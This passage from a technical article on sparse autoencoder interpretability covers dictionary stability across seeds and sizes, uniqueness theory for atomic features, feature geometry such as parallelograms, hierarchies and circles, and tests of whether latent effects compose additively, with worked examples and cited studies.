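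In a test of whether such decompositions were meaningful, a language model was given the labels of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent's own label out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 random latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained on the network's activations, and replacing them with the closest latents from that SAE made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Many entries in the large dictionary therefore look like combinations of entries in a smaller one.

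However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the supposed parts leave much of the average latent unexplained. Some pieces are associations and not parts in any ordinary sense. For instance, the latent for the Android operating system included a meta-latent for Californian cities. A network could also have a genuine feature for Einstein whose direction lies close to those of related features, and the meta-SAE would still break it down. The decomposition therefore describes the geometry of the dictionary but doesn't show that the network builds Einstein from these pieces.

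Choosing a smaller dictionary does not solve the problem, because small dictionaries miss some features. Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. Some made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the small SAE already had, while others improved it. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest latents in a 768-latent SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When the "make sure" latent was active, the small SAE's mean squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the small SAE. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size is likely to give a complete list of indivisible units. They studied two language models, and their dictionaries were all smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

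### Different seeds, different lists

Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same activations, can also learn different latents if they start from different random weights. The usual comparison, which *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) takes from Paulo and Belrose, pairs the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity. A latent counts as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both pair it with the same latent in the other SAE, with similarities above 0.7.

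Agreement between SAEs that differ only in their seed can be low. *PhysSAE* (2026) compares three such SAEs for each of several networks trained to solve physics equations, and finds an average cosine similarity of about 0.35 between matched latents. This may not carry over to language models, although *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) cites earlier work in which language-model SAEs also learned substantially different features from different seeds. Good labels don't guarantee that latents are stable, because automatic labelling can produce plausible explanations even for random latents.

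When a latent fails to reappear, the new dictionary may lack its direction altogether, or it may describe the same region of activation space with different axes, just as a map grid turned by 30° covers the same ground but no longer has an axis pointing north. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* argues that SAEs commonly recover the same subspaces but divide them differently. *PhysSAE* similarly reports that its measure of how concentrated the causal effects were stayed stable across retrained networks, even though the latents varied from seed to seed. Disagreement between seeds is therefore evidence against treating particular latents as units, but the network may still use the space they cover.

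### When the right dictionary is unique

Under some assumptions, there is exactly one right dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) define an (m, k) dictionary as m directions of length 1, together with a rule that gives each input a code, which is a list of m strengths with at most k nonzero and none negative. They also require that, for some fixed γ above zero, any weighted sum of up to 2k directions is at least γ times as long as its list of weights. Two different codes therefore never produce the same vector. If they did, their difference would be a nonzero list of weights on at most 2k directions, and the weighted sum would have length zero, which the requirement rules out.

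Their main assumption is that some (M, K) dictionary of "atomic" features rebuilds every activation exactly. They also assume that the features are rich, meaning that every set of K features occurs together and that their strengths vary enough to fill the K-dimensional space they span, and not just a few lines or planes within it. The uniqueness theorem concerns any other dictionary that also rebuilds every activation exactly. This rival must be identical to the atomic dictionary, apart from the order of its entries, if it meets any one of three conditions:

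- It has the same size M and the same limit K on active entries.
- Its limit on active entries is below K, whatever its size.
- It has fewer than M entries and a limit below 2K.

Therefore, no dictionary can describe the activations with fewer than K active entries, and one with fewer than M entries in total must sometimes use at least 2K. The theorem doesn't rule out other dictionaries that have more than M entries and use K or more at a time.

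The theorem requires richness, which coloured shapes lack. Red and blue never occur on the same object, and the strengths of "blue" and "square" are always equal. With three colours and three shapes, M is 6 and K is 2, yet the dictionary of nine compounds rebuilds every object with one active entry. If the strengths varied independently, a single "blue square" latent could not rebuild both a faintly blue square and a strongly blue one. Real text is unlikely to be fully rich either. With only 1,000 features and 10 active at a time, about 2.6 × 10²³ sets would all have to occur, and a child feature that never occurs without its parent violates the requirement.

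Trained SAEs also rebuild activations imperfectly and are probably too small, so Peng and colleagues prove a second result, the recovery principle. They assume that exactly K features are active on every input, that any feature is sometimes absent when any other is present, and that the SAE has the right k and a loss close to the best possible. The SAE then recovers every atomic feature that is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all features ranked below the top m. This guarantee is weak, because if the frequency of the feature ranked i falls as 1/i², an SAE with a hundred times as many latents is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many features. Their simulations did much better. A third result allows for hierarchies, in which the direction of a child feature is no longer unique, but a large enough SAE still has latents that fire when the parent or child is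 present.

The experiments test consequences of the theory using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two embedding models. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector.

- Common features should persist as SAEs grow. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger SAEs.
- SAEs trained on different data should share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance.
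- Large SAEs should recover both parents and children. On three test hierarchies, average recovery at every level was highest in the two largest sizes.

The matching threshold weakens the first two results. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, but a compound of two equal parts at right angles has a similarity of 0.707 with each part. "Blue" in a small SAE could therefore match "blue square" in a larger one. Comparing when latents fire is a better safeguard, because the activity of "blue" and "blue square" has a correlation of only 0.5 if all nine coloured shapes are equally common. Peng and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.7 and still found that 60% of the latents persisted for one model and 66% for the other. This is good evidence that much of a dictionary does not depend on its size, but common compounds could persist too.

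Peng and colleagues' most informative case concerns items starting with "a". In an SAE with 512 latents, the best latent for this prefix fired on 96% of items starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the figure dropped to 24% because more specific latents fired instead. With 131,072, it was back to 95%, and the SAE also had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and others. They attribute this pattern to the number of latents available for a family of features. With one latent, the SAE learns a broad mixture. With a few more, it learns combinations of the parent with each child, and with enough, it can learn the parent and children separately. The drop disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest one, which suggests that too tight a limit on active latents caused the splitting.

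### What the best dictionary can contain

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) starts from the training loss and assumes nothing about how the data arose. At a local optimum, no small change to the strengths can lower the loss. This limits which directions two latents can have, given the joint distribution of their activity.

For a pair of latents, the rule subtracts the mean from the second latent's strengths and divides the results by the size of the lowest value. The negative of the cosine between the two latents' directions must lie within the range of these scaled values on inputs where the first latent is off.

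Suppose a "labrador" latent fires at strength 1 on 5% of inputs. Its scaled value is −0.05/0.05 = −1 when it is off and 0.95/0.05 = 19 when it is on. If it sometimes fires while "dog" is off, its scaled values on those inputs range from −1 to 19, and the two latents' directions can be at any angle. If it never does, its only value when "dog" is off is −1, and the cosine between the directions must be 1, meaning they are the same. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain separate "dog" and "labrador" latents if "labrador" never fires without "dog". It can instead split "dog" into breeds, or use absorption, which turns the parent latent into "a dog, but not a labrador".

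Dorrell tested an SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on text like its training data. Violations appeared on French and German text and on computer code, where they often involved one latent that never fired without another. Training would therefore produce an SAE without hierarchies even if the network represented them.

Peng and colleagues and Dorrell agree that splitting and absorption can result from the training objective, and that an SAE has the best chance of separating features that often occur apart. In larger dictionaries, Peng and colleagues expect parents to return, while Dorrell shows that with enough latents an optimal solution can give each data point its own latent, except that points in the same direction from the offset share one. Much of this difference comes from their objectives. Dorrell studies a penalty on total strength,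 so replacing two latents with a compound always lowers the penalty. In the SAEs of Peng and colleagues, a fixed k limits the number of active latents but not their strengths, so compounds have no advantage once k is large enough for the true features. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs in their largest SAE for one model, though they used a different criterion from Dorrell's.

Nobody knows M or K for a real network, or whether its activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Even the large SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet fell well short of the exact reconstruction that the uniqueness theorem assumes. The recovery principle tolerates errors, but it requires every input to have the same number of active features, which is a simplification. The experiments used one vector per text, so the results may not hold for the residual stream, which has a vector at every token. Dorrell's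 condition needs fewer assumptions about the data, but it is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, so a pair of latents can pass without either being a feature of the network.

### Running the checks

The first step is to train several SAEs on the same activations, with at least three seeds at each of several sizes. Sparsity should vary separately from size, because the case of items starting with "a" shows that a tight sparsity limit can look like an effect of size. The next step is to record how often each latent reappears, both by direction and by when it fires, with a threshold well above 0.7 for directions. If a latent disappears with a new seed, its exact direction was an arbitrary result of that training run. The network may have a feature at a different angle in the same subspace, use the whole subspace as one unit, or not use it at all. If a latent disappears at a middle size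 and returns in a larger SAE, the more likely explanation is that the middle SAE had too few latents or allowed too few to be active at once.

The next step is to try to split the latents that reappear, either with a meta-SAE or by writing each direction as a sum of a few directions from a smaller dictionary. Random directions and shuffled labels give a baseline, since a flexible method will find some decomposition of almost anything. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses a quicker warning sign, the average similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. For example, "blue square" and "blue circle" share a part, so their directions have a cosine of 0.5 if the parts are at right angles. A successful split shows that the SAE's entry is not the smallest useful unit of description. Whether the network uses the pieces separately can be tested by removing one piece from the latent's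 direction and checking if only the matching behaviour changes, as Chanin and colleagues did with the first letter of "short". Two latents might also be similar because the network marks a feature's role by changing its direction.

The final check is whether the supposed parts occur separately. For each pair, this requires counting the inputs with both parts, only the first, only the second, and neither. These counts should come from labelled text or probes, not from the latents, because absorption can make a parent and child look as if they never occur together. If a probe detects a part where its latent is inactive, this suggests that the latent misses some cases of the part, though the network may still represent it well.

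If two parts always occur together in the training data, no SAE can be expected to separate them, so a single latent for both is not evidence that the network represents them as one feature. Unusual texts can sometimes supply one part without the other. For deceptive planning, these could be stories about honest plans and unplanned lies. If an SAE trained with enough of these texts learns two latents, the original single latent was a result of the parts always occurring together in the data. If it still learns only one, the network may have a single feature for deceptive planning, or the SAE's training loss may still be lower with one latent for the pair than with a latent for each part.

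## Looking for repeated relations among feature directions

Suppose the latents for "France", "Paris", "Japan" and "Tokyo" all reappear when researchers retrain a dictionary with new seeds and sizes. These latents may be genuine parts, and their directions might show how France is related to Paris, which their separate labels don't. If the step from the France direction to the Paris direction is the same as the step from Japan to Tokyo, and this holds for many other countries, then countries and capitals meet the second of the six conditions, repeated relations.

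### Scoring a constant difference

The oldest examples come from word vectors, which methods such as word2vec learn from how often words appear near each other. Here are invented vectors for three pairs of words.

| Pair | First word | Second word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| man, woman | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (0, 2) |
| king, queen | (4, 1) | (4.2, 3.1) | (0.2, 2.1) |
| actor, actress | (2, 5) | (1.9, 6.9) | (−0.1, 1.9) |

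King minus man plus woman gives (4, 3), which is close to queen, so these four words nearly form a parallelogram. To score all three pairs together, we can average the cosines between every two of their differences, which gives 0.99. If we match the words wrongly, as man–queen, king–actress and actor–woman, the average drops to −0.44. There are only six ways to match three pairs, so the true matching would score highest by chance one time in six. Ten pairs have 3.6 million matchings, and a random sample of a thousand gives a good baseline.

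Without this comparison, a high score is weak evidence of a repeated relation. Suppose three countries lie at (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3) and their capitals at (10, 3), (10, 1) and (10, 2). The correct pairs have an average cosine of 0.97, but all six ways of matching countries to capitals score at least 0.96. The countries form one cluster and the capitals another, so every step from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction.

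Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, searched for such patterns among the latents of SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. They computed the difference between every pair of latents and grouped similar differences, expecting each group to correspond to one relation. Grouping the raw differences finds parallelograms. Scaling the differences to the same length first also finds trapezoids, where two differences point the same way but one is longer.

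This search found mostly noise. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the model's activations on pairs of words with known relations, such as countries and capitals. In the earliest layer, the activation differences varied most along a direction that tracked the length of the word's last token. The researchers call such directions distractors.

A simplified example shows how word length can obscure a repeated relation. Suppose one coordinate increases by 3 from any country to its capital, and another counts the letters in the word. The step from Austria to Vienna is (3, −1), but the step from Switzerland to Bern is (3, −7), and the cosine between them is only 0.66. Without the letter count, the two steps are identical.

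Li and colleagues removed distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that best separate the relations relative to the scatter within each one. This greatly improved the parallelograms and trapezoids. However, the method uses the relation labels to choose its directions, and with thousands of dimensions and few word pairs it can separate even arbitrary groups. A fair test would fit the projection on some pairs, score it on others, and repeat both steps with shuffled labels. The improvement was also found in the model's activations, so it does not show that the latents contain the same patterns.

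### Hierarchy as a right angle

The step from "animal" to "mammal" adds different information from the step from "mammal" to "dog", so a constant difference is the wrong pattern to look for in a hierarchy. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, propose that the repeated relation is a right angle. In their account, moving an activation along the vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without affecting anything else. Moving from "bird" to "fish" should change which animal the model is likely to name but not the probability that it names an animal, so this step should be at a right angle to the vector for "animal".

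For example, let "animal" be (2, 0, 0), "mammal" be (2, 1, 0) and "dog" be (2, 1, 1). The vectors for "animal" and "mammal" have a cosine of 0.89, so they are far from perpendicular. But the step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to "animal", and the step from "mammal" to "dog" is (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to both "animal" and "mammal".

Park and colleagues tested this on the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. In their conference slides, the cosines between concept vectors in Gemma 2B follow the concepts' distances in WordNet. They also report that concepts in the same category, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a polytope, which is a polygon generalized to any number of dimensions. In the simplest case, the polytope is a simplex,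 such as a triangle or tetrahedron.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that the same results appear even when there is no conceptual structure to find. They obtained simplices from random sets of words. Random, untrained word vectors also showed the same geometry after whitening, a rescaling that removes correlations between coordinates. The original method also uses whitening.

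The simplices are easy to explain, since four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and random points in thousands of dimensions almost never do. The right angles can come from pooling words. Take four unrelated words with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Let "animal" be the average of all four, (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and let "mammal" be the average of the first two, (½, ½, 0, 0). The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is perpendicular to "animal", and any other two of the four words would also give a right angle. The cosine between "animal" and "mammal" is 0.71, while two sets with no words in common have a cosine of 0, so even the similarities follow the hierarchy. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate method than plain averaging to estimate their vectors, but they also pool the words under each concept.

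A suitable control therefore assigns random words to each concept while keeping the smaller word sets nested inside the larger ones. Moving finished concept vectors to random places in the hierarchy would break this nesting, so the right angles would disappear even if pooling had produced them.

Training a network to classify may also produce simplices. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites work in which the categories of a classification network converge to the corners of a simplex at the final layer. It also cites later work that finds similar geometry in language models by treating next-word prediction as a kind of classification.

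### Circles that a dictionary cuts up

Some relations repeat without giving a constant difference or a right angle. If a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, the step from each day to the next is a rotation by about 51°. But the differences point in seven directions and add up to zero, so their average pairwise cosine is −0.17, and a perfect circle would fail the parallelogram test. A better test would fit one rotation to some of the days and use it to predict the others.

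Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into two parts that vary independently or that are never active together. A location feature might split into latitude and longitude, which vary independently. A dog breed feature might split into breeds that are never active together, if each breed has its own direction. A circle does not split, because the horizontal position limits the possible vertical positions to two.

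A sparse autoencoder tends to cover such a circle with many latents. Latents can only have nonnegative strengths, so two perpendicular ones cover a quarter of the plane, and the sparsity penalty favours one active latent over two. With one active latent at a time, a dictionary needs 32 evenly spaced directions to keep the squared error below 1% everywhere on the circle, and 100 to keep it below 0.1%. Seven latents are enough to represent seven separate days. Their labels would be "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, but the order of the days would appear only in the angles between their directions.

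The training loss alone is unlikely to have placed Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary can have any angles between mutually exclusive categories, as long as each category is active on fewer than half of the inputs.

To find circles, Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the resulting shapes for irreducibility. In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, all among the 28 highest-scoring of 1,000 groups. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

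*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines such curved families more generally. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface of related activations. SAEs could in principle capture a manifold as one coherent subspace, but in practice they covered it with many local, partly redundant latents. The paper concludes that interpretability tools should work with groups of latents. A family of similar dictionary entries may therefore be a single part, so asking how its members combine may be the wrong question.

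Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. They gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 combinations for days and 144 for months.

| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

In the two larger models, they moved the activation to another day's or month's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. Placing the activation at points across the circle's plane showed that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

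Most of these experiments used circles fitted directly to the activations, but Engels and colleagues also tried the plane they had found by grouping SAE latents in layer 8 of Mistral. They measured the model's preference for the original answer over the new one, so a more negative score means a stronger effect. In layer 8, the SAE's plane scored −2.01 and the fitted circle scored −2.58. When they applied both to layer 6, the SAE's plane still scored −2.32, but the fitted circle had almost no effect, at 0.03. This suggests that a group of latents can describe a part that the network uses in more than one layer.

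GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, but it cannot do the task. It does about as well as random guessing, which would get about 7 answers right for days and 12 for months. It may use the circles for something else, so finding a circle in a dictionary is not enough to show that the network calculates with it.

### Separate subspaces for independent factors

Any day of the week can fall in any month. A network could represent the 84 combinations with a factored code, using one circle for the day and another for the month in separate planes. This takes only four dimensions and avoids giving each combination its own direction. Engels and colleagues revise the superposition hypothesis along these lines, proposing that an activation is a sum of many low-dimensional features, each in its own subspace, with the subspaces nearly perpendicular. They consider their evidence for this preliminary.

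Finding that two subspaces are nearly perpendicular is weak evidence of factoring. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016, so even unrelated planes are almost perpendicular.

Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, explains an earlier proposal by Park, Choe and Veitch that makes a more specific prediction. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change without the other. Language and gender are an example, since "king" can become "queen" or the French "roi". The steps for separable concepts may not be perpendicular in the ordinary sense, but the proposal is that they become so under a corrected inner product:

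⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

Here u and v are the two steps, and C is the covariance matrix of the vectors the model uses to score possible next words.

Suppose the gender step is u = (1, 0), the language step is v = (1, 1), and each word's vector is au + bv, where a and b vary independently across words with variance 1. The ordinary inner product of u and v is 1. The covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and the corrected inner product is 0. The steps are orthogonal under the corrected inner product because a and b are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, and they would be orthogonal however the network used them.

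A stronger test is to change one factor and check that the other stays the same. Moving an activation along the gender step should make "queen" more likely than "king" without changing the odds of French over English. Bau suspects gaps in the assumptions of the proofs, but notes that such changes seemed to separate the concepts well in the experiments. For a dictionary, the corresponding test is to find the latents for one factor, change them together, and measure the effect on the other factor's latents and on the output.

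### What superposition leaves unexplained

Superposition attributes the overlap between features to a shortage of dimensions, but Jake Mendel argues that this cannot explain why related features overlap in orderly ways. In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (Mendel, 2024), he imagines describing an activation space to someone who has to build a working copy. The description lists every feature and when it fires, but gives the directions only as random and nearly perpendicular. Even if the list were perfect, the copy would lack the circle formed by the days of the week, and a network that relied on that circle could not use the copy. Adding a full table of directions would fix the copy, but Mendel does not count the table as an explanation, because nobody understands what it contains.

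His other evidence is that maps of latents place related ones near each other, and that when a latent splits in a larger dictionary, the new latents' directions are closely related to their meanings. Adam Scherlis largely agrees in a review of the post, writing that the cosines between features have rich semantic content, which they should not have if features overlapped only for lack of space. But Scherlis objects to the post's concession that a more sophisticated account might specify the correlations between features. A full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the directions themselves, so it would contain everything that needs explaining.

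Mendel suspects that circles are the norm. But a researcher who co-wrote the paper on circles commented on the post that most groups of latents had no obvious structure. Of about 2,000 groups in Mistral 7B, only those for days and months were clearly interesting, though two-dimensional plots could have missed higher-dimensional shapes.

### Geometry from word counts

The training data could produce repeated relations among feature directions, which superposition alone does not. Suppose "queen" appears near "she" eight times as often as "king" does, and "woman" appears near "she" eight times as often as "man". Word2vec roughly encodes the logarithms of such ratios, so the words in each pair would differ by about log 8 with respect to "she". If the two pairs also have matching ratios for other context words, the four word vectors form a parallelogram.

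Circles can arise in a similar way. Suppose the frequency with which two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the yearly cycle. Each row of the matrix of these frequencies is then the previous row shifted by one place. The main patterns of variation in such a matrix are waves around the year, and plotting the months against the two slowest waves gives a circle. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) cites derivations of this kind for parallelograms and for smooth shapes such as circles and maps.

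Their own paper extends the idea to hierarchies. They assume, and confirm in text, that words closer together in WordNet appear together more often. For example, "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" could each have a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the other word in its branch and 0.2 with words in the other branch. The similarity matrix then has four perpendicular patterns, and the eigenvalue of each measures how much of the structure it accounts for.

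| Pattern (flower, tree, bird, fish) | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing | 1.9 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Plants from animals | 1.1 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | Flowers from trees | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | Birds from fish | 0.5 |

Broad distinctions come before fine ones whenever words in the same branch are more similar than words in different branches. The step from bird to fish is also perpendicular to the step from plants to animals, because birds and fish are equally similar to plants. Park and colleagues derived their geometry from how concept vectors should behave, but much of it therefore also follows from counts of word pairs.

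Nava and Wyart prove the coarse-to-fine order for larger symmetrical trees and find it in word2vec vectors for many small hierarchies sampled from WordNet. The order also holds well in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score output words. Each concept in their test is a single word with its own vector, so the result cannot come from pooling. Random perpendicular vectors would not show the order, because their eigenvalues would all be equal. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry is real and robust but does not require a special mechanism for hierarchies.

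Li and colleagues found a link between joint activity and direction among latents too. They grouped the latents of a layer-12 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B by how often they fired in the same stretch of 256 tokens. Latents in the same group, such as one for mathematics and code, were also close together in space. The match was 954 standard deviations above the result for shuffled group labels, and latents' directions predicted their groups 74 standard deviations better than random directions did. These figures rule out chance, but they do not measure how strong the link is. Part of the link may also come from the SAE, because Dorrell's condition ties the angle between two latents to when they fire.

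These findings do not refute Mendel's argument, because none of the derivations uses superposition. But the derivations weaken the case for his expectation that the geometry matters for the network's computation, since regular data can produce regular geometry whether or not later layers use it. Mendel himself notes that the data contain far more structure than a model uses, and that a powerful interpretability method can find structure the model cannot use.

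### Controls and a test of use

Three controls deal with patterns that arise without a shared relation.

| Control | Procedure | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Repeat the whole analysis, including any whitening, on random vectors | Right angles and simplices that almost any vectors would form in so many dimensions |
| Shuffled labels | Match the pairs at random, or give concepts random words while keeping the nesting | Steps between two clusters, and patterns that come from pooling |
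| Matched frequency | Score unrelated pairs whose words differ by the same amount in frequency and length | A shared step that only reflects how common or how long the words are |

A relation that passes all three tests could still come from the word counts alone, so the remaining test is to intervene along the shared direction. For countries and capitals, researchers would average the difference over half of the pairs and add that average to the activation for a country from the other half, such as Japan. If the added vector works as "capital of" in later layers, the probability of "Tokyo" should rise more than the probability of other capitals. If all capitals become equally likely, the direction means only "capital city".

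Useful baselines for this intervention are a random vector of the same length and the average difference for another relation, such as country to language. Shuffling the pairs does not provide a baseline, because the average difference is the same however we match the capitals with the countries. For a circle, the intervention is a rotation, and the baseline is a move of the same length in another plane.

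The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer and token position. In Mistral, information about the starting day moves to the last token of the prompt in layers 15 to 17. After those layers, changing the circle at the original token has little effect. Researchers should therefore try several layers and positions before concluding that a network does not use a relation.

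## Testing whether joint effects follow from single effects

Suppose a dictionary has stable latents for "yellow" and "shovel", and the network reads a sentence about a yellow shovel. The third of the six conditions, a rule of combination, is met if we can predict what happens from what "yellow" and "shovel" do separately. For the dictionary, the simplest prediction is that "yellow shovel" activates the same latents as the two words do separately. For behaviour, the simplest prediction is that removing both latents changes the output by the sum of the changes from removing each one.

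Either prediction can hold without the other. Two latents may fire together exactly as expected while a later layer responds only when both are present. An SAE may also use one compound latent in place of two, even when the effects of the underlying features add perfectly.

### The union test

Bolik and colleagues call the set of active latents a signature, and compare the signature of a combination with the union of the signatures of its parts. In an invented example, "yellow" activates latents 5 and 41, "shovel" activates 3, 8 and 20, and "yellow shovel" activates 3, 5, 8 and 77. The combination activates three of the five latents in the union, so recall is 0.6. Three of the four latents it activates are in the union, so precision is 0.75. Recall drops when the combination loses latents, and precision drops when it adds new ones.

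They first ran the test on artificial activations, where they knew the true features. Each activation was a sum of nearly perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. There were 10 to 100 features, each with a 20% chance of being active. Recall and precision were mostly between 0.8 and 1, and the main failure was that narrow SAEs lost some expected latents. In a larger version with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 features, SAEs with far too few latents failed, but scores rose sharply as the number of latents approached the number of features. With 5,000 features, some SAEs passed with fewer latents than features.

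A third version took its directions from a real dictionary for Gemma 3 270M. Wide SAEs typically passed again, and those with about 200 latents did worst. Some even narrower SAEs scored well, but Bolik and colleagues treat this result with caution because many inputs may activate the same few coarse latents. A latent that fires on every input will never be missing from a union, so a good score should be compared with the overlap between unrelated inputs.

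These experiments show that a wide SAE can pass the test if activations are sums of independent features. Features in real text are rarely independent, so the toy model is an easy case.

### Yellow shovels in real models

For real text, Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 sequences that start with a noun and add as many as five compatible adjectives, such as colours and sizes. They put each phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and looked at the latents active on the noun's tokens. They measured the share of the bare noun's latents that no longer fire once the adjectives are added. This covers only part of the union test, since it ignores the adjectives' latents and any new ones.

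The noun typically lost between 20% and 60% of its latents. The share lost grew with the number of adjectives and often with depth. In deep layers, a single adjective removed about half. Later adjectives usually removed fewer latents than the first. The pattern was broadly similar in eight models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 3 27B.

A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so these losses count against treating active latents as a simple bag of properties. But the measure ignores activation strength, so a latent that falls from 0.05 to 0 counts as much as one that falls from 5 to 0. Adding an adjective also changes the word before the noun and may change what the model expects next, and some of the noun's latents may track these changes. A useful baseline would be the share of latents lost when the wording changes but the description does not, as in "Here is a shovel".

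Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to the activations of earlier layers on the longer phrase and found that many of the lost latents had been active there. For Gemma 3 270M, few of the lost latents had been active earlier when the loss occurred in an early layer, about 60% had been when it occurred in a middle layer, and a smaller share had been when it occurred in a late layer. The share was roughly 40% throughout Llama 3.1 8B and roughly 80% in Mistral 7B. In most Gemma models, these latents had usually been active on the noun itself. An SAE can be inaccurate on activations from a layer it was not trained on, but the result suggests that the network often represents the noun's features and then stops doing so at that position.

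They also checked how far each lost latent was from firing, using its value before the ReLU or similar function sets it to zero. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of these latents had values close to zero on the noun, as if the feature had faded. In Mistral, almost all the values were clearly negative. The same rate of loss can therefore come from different changes in the activations.

### Absorption, interference and a fixed budget

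The SAE could cause some of the losses, for example through absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one. Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs had similar losses. These SAEs learn to rebuild activations from small subsets of their latents as well as from the full set, which helps preserve general latents. But the study used Matryoshka SAEs only on Gemma 3 models and other types only on other models, so the comparison changes both the network and the type of SAE. Matryoshka training also reduces absorption without eliminating it.

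Interference is another possible cause. If a "shovel" latent reads 0.3 and "yellow" adds a vector of length 2 with a cosine of −0.2 to its direction, the reading falls to −0.1 and the latent switches off, although the shovel feature is still there. To estimate this effect, Bolik and colleagues added random mixtures of latent directions to the nouns' activations. In Gemma models, mixtures with positive weights caused losses as large as those from real adjectives in some early and middle layers, but the losses did not grow with depth, as those from real adjectives tended to. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, the mixtures caused heavy losses whatever the signs of the weights, yet real adjectives caused about as much loss as in Gemma. Interference probably contributes, but it does not explain the pattern. However, the mixtures contained up to 2,000 latents, so they only roughly approximate the effect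 of one adjective.

Top-k SAEs fail the union test because they always activate the same number of latents, not because of anything in the network. If k is 32 and "yellow" and "shovel" share no latents, their union has 64, but the SAE can activate only 32 for the phrase, so recall cannot exceed 0.5. Any new latent must also replace one from the union. The test is therefore informative only for SAEs whose number of active latents can vary.

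### Removing latents and measuring the output

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, test the prediction about behaviour. They never ask the SAE to encode a new combination, so neither absorption nor a fixed k can make latents vanish during the test. For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. Take the 16 most active latents at one layer and token position. Each contributes its strength times its direction to the activation.
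2. Choose a random subset S to keep and subtract the contributions of the others. Leave everything else in place, including the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild.
3. Run the remaining layers and record one number, g(S). For subject-verb agreement, this is how much higher the model scores the correct verb form than the wrong one.

If effects add up, g(S) equals a constant plus a fixed amount for each latent kept. The SAE Additivity Residual, SAR₁, is the share of the variance in g(S) that the best model of this form does not explain when each latent is kept with probability 1/2.

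Take two latents, A and B, with these responses:

| Latents kept | Response | Best additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only A | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Only B | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The mean response is 1.5 and the variance is 2.25. The additive fit has a mean squared error of 0.25, so SAR₁ is 0.25/2.25 = 0.11, and the fit explains 89% of the variance. But each latent alone raises the response by 1, so adding the single effects predicts 2 for the pair. The actual response is 4, so the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2.

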